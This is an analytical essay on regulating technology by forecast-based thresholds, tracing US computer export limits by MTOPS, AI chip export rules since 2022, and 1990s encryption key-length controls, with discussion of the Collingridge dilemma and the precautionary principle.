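# Regulating technology on forecasts of what it will do: the historical record and what it implies for AI thresholds

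## What does it mean to regulate a capability that does not exist yet?

Governments write most technology rules for machines that people already use. For a smaller number of rules, legislators or officials forecast what a technology will be able to do in a few years and write the rule for that. Limits on the speed of cars and limits on the speed of computers show the difference.

When American engineers set the speed limit for a stretch of road, they start from the existing traffic. They measure how fast drivers go when nothing holds them up, read at least twelve months of crash reports, and look at the lanes, driveways and pedestrians. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), the federal guide to the procedure, lists changes to the road or its surroundings among the reasons for a new study, and engineers also measure again if the traffic changes.

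In October 1995 the United States revised its limits on selling powerful computers abroad, basing them on a forecast of which computers would soon be common. According to the White House fact sheet *Export Controls on Computers*, officials expected machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second, a measure of computing speed) to be widely on sale within two years. A limit based on the computers already common in 1995 would have been lower, but officials wanted a policy that would hold up for 18 to 24 months. They therefore required an individual license for every sale above 7,000 MTOPS to buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia.

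The computer limit is a forecast-based rule, meaning that its content or timing depends on what its drafters expect a technology to do later, not on what it does when they write. The boundary is a bit fuzzy, since a speed limit also assumes that next year's traffic will look much like this year's. But people who draft a forecast-based rule expect change and build the expected change into the text.

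Such rules have one of three aims, and the aim determines which forecasting errors do harm. A restrictive rule holds back a capability that regulators fear. The export limit is one, and it fails if fast computers spread sooner than officials expected. A performance mandate requires an industry to meet a standard that it cannot yet meet. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, before anyone had a proven way of doing it. Such a mandate is likely to fail if nobody develops the technology to meet it. An enabling rule makes legal room for a technology that lawmakers welcome, as Nevada did for driverless cars in 2011, years before anyone could hire one. An enabling rule does little harm if the technology arrives late. The bigger risk is that the technology takes a different form from the one the law describes.

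### Thresholds and proxies

Many forecast-based rules use a threshold, usually a number, above which duties or prohibitions apply. The number seldom measures what worries the regulator. In 1995, American officials worried that computers would be used in weapons programs and for other military purposes. Inspecting a computer before it ships doesn't reveal how it will be used, so they relied on speed as a proxy, meaning an easily measured substitute for military use.

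Laws often rely on proxies, and *Regulation by generalization* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) defends them. Travelers who carry more than $10,000 in cash into or out of the United States must report it. Carrying cash is legal, but people who carry that much are more likely than other travelers to be laundering money or trading drugs. The voting age of eighteen is a proxy for the maturity to vote, and speed limits rest on a probable link between speed and harm. Regulators accept proxies because the real concern is often hidden, becomes visible only after the damage is done, or would require a separate judgment in every case.

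A proxy also catches some innocent people. New York once banned the sale of magazines without covers because retailers were sending back only the covers to claim refunds on unsold copies, then selling the coverless copies. The state's highest court struck down the ban in 1961 because a few sellers might be honest. Schauer and Zeckhauser think it is a mistake to reject a law for this reason, because nearly every legal category is imprecise and a legal system could hardly regulate anything without imprecise ones.

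Their defense is convincing for cash and birthdays, where the link between the indicator and the concern stays about the same over time. It is weaker for technology. Seventeen-year-olds are roughly as mature as they were thirty years ago, but a computer that only a few laboratories can afford may be an ordinary office machine some years later, and by then its speed is poor evidence about its owner. A forecast-based threshold therefore depends on two guesses, that the indicator tracks the concern today and that it will keep doing so while the rule is in force. President Clinton's *Statement on Reform of Computer Export Controls* (1995) called for controls on exports that matter for national security and are not so widely sold that controls cannot work. Both conditions shift as computers get faster. AI rules triggered by a set amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations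 used to train a model) depend on the same two guesses.

### The dilemma of control

Waiting would replace the guesses with facts. The best-known account of the drawback of waiting is the "dilemma of control," which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's bad effects, he argued, people must both know the effects are coming and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow."

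*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could have altered the car fairly easily, but they could not foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in gasoline. Everybody knows about those effects today, but changing the car now means changing many other things that have grown up around it.

Regulators who write a forecast-based rule are trying to act on the early side of the dilemma, using a forecast in place of the missing knowledge. Collingridge thought this hopeless because, in his view, people deciding about a new technology do not even know what the possible outcomes are, so they cannot sensibly put odds on them. He advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Review clauses and sunset clauses are rough equivalents in legislation. A review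 clause requires or allows officials to update a rule on a schedule or when conditions change, and a sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.

Croy makes a good objection to Collingridge's remedy of keeping decisions easy to correct. Doing so costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend and where, which takes some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. A planner in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew to watch the air. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was also new, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the gasoline car.

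Experience since 1980 mostly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the record of environmental and safety regulation, treats the dilemma as real but much less disabling than Collingridge suggested. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways. Engineers who have never seen a particular engine still know what burning fuel puts into the air, and regulators can work from that. The article finds that control has gone badly for harms with a newly discovered cause, harms that depend heavily on how people and governments respond to an invention, and harms from broad, loosely defined capabilities. Fast computers, encryption and AI are all broad capabilities whose harm depends on who uses them and for what, so the fairly good record on air pollution gives only weak grounds for optimism about them.

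### The pacing problem and the precautionary principle

People arguing about early rules usually also raise the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology moves faster than governance. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, put it in roughly those words to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection he edited with Allenby and Herkert, he argues that computing and biology have sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. In one of his examples, Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard changing, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. His remedies include sunset clauses and compulsory reviews.

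The main objection is that laws written quickly to keep up with technology must rely on forecasts of it, which are unreliable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that early statutes have hidden harms, such as biased enforcement and industries gaining control of their regulators, and concludes that law must not chase technology, however fast it moves. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American think tank AEI, makes a milder case for patience. It compares a regulator's freedom to wait with a financial option, which is worth more when the future is uncertain, and counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and similar documents that already bear on AI. Marchant himself partly agrees. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he wrote that legislators often enact binding law prematurely, before people understand or agree on the issue,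 and he preferred guidelines and private standards because they are easier to abandon. Slow law and premature law can evidently both cause problems, sometimes for the same technology.

The precautionary principle concerns how much proof a regulator needs before acting. Governments endorsed a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which held that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called mild versions sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*, but he rejects strong versions, which place the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and call for regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong version "leads in no direction at all," because regulating and doing nothing both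 create risks. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* defends the view that the principle can work as a coherent decision rule. The mild version permits a government to act on an uncertain forecast, but it does not specify how much uncertainty is too much.

### Judging the forecast and judging the rule

Whether a forecast came true and whether the rule based on it did good are separate questions that need different evidence, so the forecast's accuracy is not enough to judge the rule.

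Anyone can check a forecast against what arrived, provided its authors wrote it down at the time. It usually has several parts: what the technology would do, by when, how widely it would spread, and what harm or benefit would follow. Officials can get the speed of computers right and their uses wrong. Whether the rule did good depends on a comparison that nobody can observe directly, with how things would have gone without it, and the costs of obeying the rule belong in that comparison too. The two answers can come in any combination. These are four imaginary outcomes for an export limit on computers:

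| | The rule did good | The rule did no good, or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The forecast was right** | Computers improve on schedule, the fastest ones stay scarce, and weapons programs abroad go without them. | Computers improve on schedule, but weapons designers manage with slower ones, and exporters lose sales for nothing. |
| **The forecast was wrong** | Computers improve faster than expected and the limit is soon out of date, but first it delays one dangerous program by a crucial year. | Computers improve faster than expected, foreign firms sell machines above the limit, and only domestic exporters suffer. |

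A wrong forecast leading to a good result is perhaps easiest to imagine under a performance mandate. Carmakers might miss an emissions deadline by years and still build cleaner cars than they would have without the mandate.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle." Electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to be safe. Customers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast. A mandate relies on a similar effect, since the order to improve is supposed to cause the improvement. A restrictive rule has the opposite effect, because if it works, the feared harm does not happen and the people who predicted it look wrong.

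That makes success hard to see, because a harm that a rule prevented looks the same afterwards as a harm that was never coming. Nuclear power is a good test of how well we can tell the two apart. Many people in the 1970s expected catastrophe from it, and Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* sets out the harm since then. Projected radiation deaths are zero for the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and round to zero for Fukushima in 2011, although the Fukushima evacuation killed roughly fifty elderly and ill people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the 1986 accident, and projections add about 4,000 later cancer deaths.

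The article credits nuclear power's safety record to precaution, in the form of layers of backup safety systems and a small number of sites run by competent operators. Chernobyl, which had a dangerous design and operators who lacked training, was the accident that killed people with radiation, so the precautions probably mattered. Yet even Chernobyl's death toll is well below the 13,200 deaths that the article attributes to pollution from American coal plants in 2010 alone, which suggests that the fears were exaggerated as well. A comparison with a place or period that lacked the precaution is about the best evidence one can hope for in these disputes, and for many rules no such comparison exists.

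Another difficulty with famous cases is that someone selected them. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* opens with a vicar who wanted to root out printing and an Ohio school board that called the railroad a device of Satan, then advises regulators to deal with the effects of AI rather than chase fears of the technology itself. The advice may be sound, but the anecdotes are weak support for it because they are drawn from fears that people remember for having been ridiculous. A writer with the opposite view could begin with lead. Genus and Stirling recall that the findings of one dominant expert in the 1930s led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The Brookings essay also relies on its own forecast that research on humanlike AI was not moving at the feared pace, and that forecast now looks wrong.

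Collingridge drew his examples mainly from nuclear power, pollution and the car, which were already causing problems or controversy when he wrote. Well-documented rules also tend to be the ones people fought over, because a rule that worked without fuss, or never applied to anything, leaves few hearings and lawsuits to study. Counting the famous cases therefore cannot give a success rate for forecast-based rules, though the cases can help explain why a particular rule worked or failed.

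## What happened when the United States limited computer exports by speed?

The American limits on computer exports are better documented than most forecast-based rules. From late 1997 the President had to justify each new limit to Congress, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the reasoning. Some of the documented forecasts were too low, and one was far too high.

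### The Cold War controls

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful goods away from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s exporters needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries.

There is a decent case that the controls worked. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study, called them "effective beyond reasonable expectations" because they knew of few cases in which hostile countries had covertly acquired and used Western supercomputers. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, add that the collapse of the Soviet bloc confirmed the woeful state of its technology.

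But planned economies might have built poor computers even without the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) attributes Russia's trouble in building commercially viable fast computers to economic problems and a lack of customers. The Cold War controls also required little forecasting. A handful of firms in allied countries made the computers, and governments restricted nearly every machine, so nobody had to predict which speeds would be common in two years.

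Personal computers ended that arrangement. By the mid-1980s manufacturers around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first group for export. From then on officials had to separate ordinary computers from the ones worth controlling, and they used speed to do it.

### MTOPS and the four tiers

CoCom adopted MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as its measure in 1990 because it gave one figure for every kind of machine, whatever the software. Engineers calculate a computer's rating from its hardware specifications, without running a program. The main inputs are how many operations the processors can perform each second and the length of the numbers they handle. Intel's 386, a desktop chip of the late 1980s, rates about 6 MTOPS.

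The October 1995 revision took effect the following January and sorted the world into four tiers:

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programs |
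| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and a few others | Sales essentially prohibited |

According to GAO, the number of export licenses the Commerce Department approved for fast computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. But exporters now had to determine for themselves whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian or military, and some officials and industry representatives thought companies lacked the information to do so, especially in China. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 over the illegal shipment of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and was fined $8.5 million. Late in 1997, Congress partly reversed the change by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS, which gave the government ten days to object.

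### How the Stanford study chose a limit

The 7,000 figure came largely from the Stanford study, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. Goodman and colleagues had about three months to complete it. They argued that a speed limit on exports makes sense only if three premises hold. For the limit to have a purpose, there must be important military problems that people cannot solve properly without very fast computers, and some country of concern must have the scientific and military skill to work on such problems. For the limit to work, the computers must also have features that allow governments to control who gets them.

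The study then turned the premises into two numbers. The first, the lower bound of controllability, is the performance level below which computers are sold too widely for export controls to work. The estimate took into account how many units of each model manufacturers sold, how big and expensive the machines were, how many dealers handled them, and how easily an owner could add processors. The study assumed that a model escaped control about two years after it went on sale, because by then early buyers are replacing their machines and the manufacturer may no longer know where the old ones go.

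The upper bound came from military uses. The researchers asked people who did military computing for the least powerful computer they could usefully work on, then looked for the least demanding uses that still required more than the lower bound. One group of uses, including acoustic sensor development and radar image processing, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. A limit above those figures would allow the export of computers capable of this work.

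A sensible limit in mid-1995 was therefore at least 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS and at most 7,000. The government chose the top of that range for civilian buyers in tier 3, which left room for the lower bound to rise. Its limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers is harder to understand, since control at that level was already hopeless, according to the study. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at that limit.

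The range can close from both ends. The lower bound rises as fast computers get cheaper. The upper bound falls as better software lets engineers do an old job on a smaller machine, unless demanding new jobs appear. Goodman and his coauthors thought that most military uses had already fallen below the lower bound, including the design of a nuclear weapon that would explode, but not some of the more refined work on nuclear weapons.

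GAO made two fair criticisms of the study. First, the study had no data to show that computers became uncontrollable at the stated speeds, and its cutoffs were vague. For instance, it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Second, it did not assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, although the government had asked for such an assessment. The principal author replied that the government did not collect enough information to make one. The lower bound was therefore an informed judgment, and the second premise had very little evidence behind it.

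### Did the forecast hold?

Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to rise from 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

This forecast was good for single machines. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials in August 2000 expected computers with eight mass-market processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the next comparable limit, for tier 3, just above that, at 28,000. A lower bound somewhat above 16,000 at the end of 1999 fits those figures well.

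For groups of linked computers, the forecast was much too low to be useful. By May 1999 people had built systems of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was more than four times the 16,000 in the forecast and two and a half times the limit that officials set the following year. The forecast was technically correct, because it said only that the bound would exceed 16,000. The forecasters had also admitted that they had barely considered linked machines and had asked for a separate study of them.

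There was also disagreement about what "uncontrollable" meant. GAO looked at foreign availability, meaning how readily buyers could get the computers from suppliers outside the United States, and in 1998 it found little. Japan and Germany had their own export controls, and the best machines built in China and India probably ran at 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept in a global market. The Stanford study had mostly forecast when American companies would be selling too many machines for anyone to track. That forecast depended partly on the policy it was meant to guide. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 fast computers to China without individual licenses because the new rule allowed it.

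The study warned that few detailed projections would hold for much more than a year and recommended a review at least every twelve months, which may have been its best advice. The government left the tier 3 limit unchanged for three and a half years, then changed it five times in the next two and a half. The dates and figures below come mostly from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The first two rows give the general definition of a supercomputer, and the rest give the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3.

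| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Starting point, 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the United States revised the limit seven times in eight years, raising it nearly a thousandfold. The final limit was 974 times the first, or 9.9 doublings, so it doubled every 9.7 months on average.

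Computers did not improve that fast, and the average combines three different periods. The first two changes raised the limit 36-fold in about two years, largely to catch up with workstations already on the market. From January 1996 to August 2000, the limit doubled about every 27 months, close to the pace the Stanford forecast implied. Over the next 17 months it rose almost sevenfold, doubling about every six months. By then many officials had lost faith in the limit. When Clinton raised it to 85,000 in his last month in office, he said he would rather end the controls, because no meaningful standard for them was left, but the law required him to keep them.

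### Why clustering broke the measure

A laboratory that could not buy one fast computer could buy a hundred slower ones, connect them with standard networking equipment, and divide the calculation among them, a method called clustering. Export licenses applied to individual machines, so the laboratory could buy them all without a license if each one was below the limit.

In February 2000, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." GAO agreed and called the control system ineffective. Its report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had listed as a possible contributor to weapons programs, was advertising its own cluster design.

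But a cluster can be slower than a supercomputer with the same rating. Its machines exchange results over a network, and if a problem requires constant exchange, they spend much of their time waiting. Goodman and colleagues describe a test in which workstations on an ordinary office network ran a weather model four times slower than a single-processor Cray supercomputer rated at only 500 MTOPS. Adding machines beyond eight helped little. Scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without commercial software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

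The MTOPS rating could not capture any of this. It depended heavily on the processors' clock speed and left out memory access time and the speed of the connections between processors. Specialists who met in December 1997 found that, even for single systems, calculated and actual performance could differ by a factor of two. An advisory committee considered replacements, such as counting processors or timing a standard calculation, but none dealt with clusters.

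Some experts proposed to GAO that the government tie the limit to the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers and require a license for any machine fast enough to make the list. The limit would then have risen as computers got faster, without a forecast. It would still have missed clusters put together after delivery, and being among the fastest 500 has no fixed relation to what a weapons designer needs.

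*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the Stanford team's 1998 follow-up study, reexamined the premises and found the controls still viable but much weaker than before. It was becoming hard to name a use of computers that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible without a machine that governments could still control.

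### The servers that did not arrive

The 2001 forecast erred in the opposite direction. That August an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. A server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would rate about 190,000 MTOPS. Defense officials later recalled industry representatives telling them that such servers would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the long-term market that mattered, and that foreign competitors would take it if the limit stayed at 85,000 MTOPS.

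President George W. Bush adopted the forecast in his December 2001 report to Congress, which named ten companies, including Dell, IBM, Hitachi and the French firm Bull, that would be making 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. In January 2002 he announced the new limit of 190,000.

GAO contacted all ten companies. As of May 2002 one, Unisys, was making the server. Its director of government affairs was a cochairman of the coalition that had asked for the change. Other companies said they would not introduce one in 2002 or had no plans to, because there was no software or demand for such a powerful machine. A market research firm had no record of any shipments in the first quarter.

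The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast through a formal assessment of foreign availability, which its regulations provide for. Officials told GAO they had not done one because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources. Staff had looked at the manufacturers' websites, where GAO found little to support the forecast. The commercial pressure was also weaker than the letter implied. In 2001 the department received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, six of them for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

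The law also required the President to address the military uses of the newly freed computers and their effect on national security, but the report gave little analysis of either. It argued that the computers would be of little value to countries with no experience using them, and did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. Officials there told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS figure was based on the market and what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

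The Commerce Department rejected the criticism. Secretary Donald Evans wrote that the administration had conducted a thorough review, taken advice from other agencies and consulted allies. The department conceded that the market for the servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated." But it argued that mass-produced Itanium chips and easy clustering made the same computing power widely available, and that the tests in the statute were too static to account for this.

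The State Department agreed that the analysis had gaps but still thought the conclusion was correct. It believed that fast computers could not be controlled effectively. It said weapons designers could do the vast majority of their work on uncontrolled machines, though it might take slightly longer, and that some of the countries subject to the controls were perhaps among the best at writing software for clusters. GAO replied that the President's report had not relied on clustering, and that an October 2001 Defense Department study had found clusters inferior to the best single machines. Defense officials disagreed among themselves about how much that mattered.

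The State Department's argument is the strongest defense of the new limit, and GAO had made part of it in 2000 by calling the old system ineffective. The decision could have been defensible even though the forecast was bad. But if clusters had made the limit pointless, that was a reason to rethink the controls openly, and it did not justify 190,000 in particular. Officials chose that number because of a product, and nearly all their information about the product came from people who wanted to sell it. Nothing in GAO's account shows that a foreign weapons program gained from the change. Still, setting the limit too high was the more serious risk, because the government could not easily get back a computer once it had been shipped. If the limit had stayed too low for another year, companies would have filed a few more applications, most of which the government would have approved.

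### The new formula of 2006

Officials had doubted MTOPS since at least 1997 but did not replace it until 2006, partly because Congress had written the measure into the 1998 defense authorization act, which also set the reporting rules. The Commerce Department told GAO that it needed a change in the law to drop MTOPS, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions. After the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, reached an agreement, the administration instead changed the formula by regulation and sent Congress a report to justify the new limit.

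The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained the change in the final rule. MTOPS gave credit for short, simple operations that cheap chips perform in bulk for sound and video, which overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on long (64-bit) numbers, the kind that scientific work needs. It then multiplies the speed by a weight:

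adjusted peak performance = weight × peak 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits many military calculations. The result is in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, after weighting). When the limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, a machine with vector processors needed a license above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a machine with other processors needed one above 2.5 trillion. The weights roughly matched the performance that government testers had observed on real programs.

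Officials had also improved how they set the limit. They relied on tests, the Defense and Energy Departments' own purchases, and clusters China had already built that appeared on the list of the 500 fastest computers. They used a forecast only for the limit on computer software and technology, 0.04, which came from chip manufacturers' projections of what they would be producing at the end of 2007.

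### Limits on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department went back to limiting exports by speed, this time for the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The first rule for China covered chips whose processing score (operations per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers processed) reached 4,800 and that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-exchange threshold addressed the old problem of clustering, since AI developers train large models on thousands of linked chips.

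Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, redesigned its products to stay within the limits. Its A100 chip exceeded both, so within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the department dropped the data-exchange test and relied on the processing score and a measure of processing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored 2,368, just under a 2,400 threshold in the new rule, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 too, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses.

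MTOPS limits had mostly failed because commercially available computers came to exceed them. The chip limits had a different weakness: a single large manufacturer could read the rule and design chips it didn't cover. The limits also stayed the same while chips improved, so each year they kept Chinese buyers further behind the best products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that this was causing the company to lose the Chinese market to local rivals such as Huawei. The computer industry had given a similar warning about foreign competitors in 2001.

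In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy of generally refusing licenses for the stronger chips. It agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 fell within these limits, with a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the original 2022 threshold.

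## What happened when exported encryption was limited by key length?

In the 1990s the United States also limited the strength of encryption American companies could sell abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, can unscramble it. Officials used key length as a proxy for how dangerous an export was, much as they used speed for computers.

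Two forecasts shaped the dispute over how long the keys in exported encryption should be. Cryptographers forecast how soon cheap hardware would break short keys. The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, forecast that long keys would prevent them from reading what they intercepted.

### Why each added bit doubles the work

Even if a cipher has no flaw, an attacker can use a brute-force search, trying one key after another until the message becomes readable. On average, the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them. Each bit is a one or a zero, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, so the search takes 65,536 times as long.

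The work of trying every key is easy to divide among machines. Each can test its own share without waiting for the others, so doubling the hardware halves the time.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. So a foreign customer who might accept a slower computer to save money had no such reason to accept a weak key.

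### The rules from 1992 to 2000

The government had long classed encryption as a munition, so most exporters needed a State Department license. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the law on munitions did not require officials to consider whether encryption was available abroad. In 1992 Congressman Mel Levine introduced a bill to free commercially available encryption from these controls, and the NSA agreed to a compromise. Reason's *Code Words* reported at the time that the agency approved two ciphers from RSA Data Security, a California company, and agreed to hear industry's requests for looser rules twice a year.

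The approved ciphers could use keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break such a key in about a month. The twice-yearly meetings gave industry something like a review clause, but four years later the 40-bit limit still applied to most software.

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and raised the limit to 56 bits for exporters who promised to develop "key recovery" within two years. In a key recovery system, a third party holds a spare key that the government can obtain. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The table leaves out the special terms for banks and the bans on sales to embargoed countries.

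| Date of rule | What most exporters could sell | What people had publicly broken by about then |
|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | 40-bit keys, with two approved ciphers | No public break yet |
| December 1996 | 56-bit keys with a promise of key recovery, or any length with key recovery built in | A 40-bit key in 3.5 hours (January 1997) |
| September 1998 | 56-bit keys, no promise needed | A 56-bit key in 56 hours (July 1998) |
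| January 2000 | Any length to most non-government buyers, after a technical review | A 56-bit key in about 22 hours (January 1999) |

In 1998 the government allowed exports of 56-bit keys without conditions, but only after a private group had shown that it could break one in a weekend or so. Diffie and Landau call the change too little, too late, because customers around the world already expected 128 bits.

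Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States. But the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building two versions of a product was expensive. Selling a stronger version at home also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere, so the export limit also made American users less secure.

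### How soon would short keys fail?

In a study published in January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and five other specialists calculated how long a brute-force search would take with the hardware on sale in late 1995. A $400 card with a programmable chip would find a 40-bit key in about five hours, at eight cents a key. A company with $300,000 worth of custom chips would need three hours to find a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). An intelligence agency with $300 million would need 12 seconds.

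"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" concluded that data encrypted in 1996 should be protected by keys of at least 75 bits. A $300 million code-breaking machine would need about 70 days to find a key of that length, at a cost of $19 million per key.

They then allowed for better computers. Some secrets have to last for decades, and so do some encryption systems, so they asked what would still be safe in 20 years. They assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling cancels one bit of key length:

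20 years = 240 months, and 240 ÷ 18 = 13.3 doublings, or about 13 extra bits

The study rounded this up to 14, which gives 89 bits, and recommended at least 90. The calculation covers brute-force attacks on ordinary computers, not undiscovered flaws in the cipher or the effect of quantum computers.

Forty-bit keys had already been broken. In August 1995 a French researcher found the key to a test message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Another group had found it about two hours earlier. Later that month volunteers on the internet did it again in less than 32 hours.

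DES lasted a little longer. In 1997 volunteers pooling their computers took about five months to find a 56-bit key, and early in 1998 another group took 39 days. Then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the export rules, built a machine to search for DES keys. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it consisted of a personal computer and about 1,500 custom chips, and the project cost about $210,000. In July 1998 it tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

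Senior officials had been telling Congress that breaking encryption by searching for the key was impractical. At a House hearing in June 1997, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break one message. "64 bits, 7,000 years," Crowell replied. At the speed of EFF's machine, which cost less than a tenth as much, a 64-bit search would take about three years on average. A Cray can do many kinds of calculation, but a key search needs only a chip that does one simple thing very fast. In March 1998, Robert Litt of the Justice Department told senators that breaking a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 computers over four months, and that the FBI had no such resources. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported that on June 8, five weeks before EFF cracked DES, he was still denying that the FBI could do so.

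Michael Wiener, who co-wrote the 1996 study, published a design for a million-dollar DES-breaking machine in 1993, so the officials could have known better, and the NSA's specialists very probably did. The testimony also supported the administration's argument for key recovery, because a government that cannot break codes has a stronger case for holding spare keys. The testimony is therefore safer to read as advocacy than as the agency's real forecast.

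The 1996 study was not exact either. Its estimate does not merit the description "dead-on," which Dr. Dobb's gave to earlier predictions of the cost of such a machine. EFF designed its machine to find a key in an average of 4.5 days. Allowing for the smaller budget, that is about 25 times slower than the study's estimate for custom chips, even though EFF built the machine two and a half years later, when chips should have been faster. Some of the gap arises because EFF counted $80,000 for design and testing for a single machine, while the study mostly counted the cost of chips in bulk.

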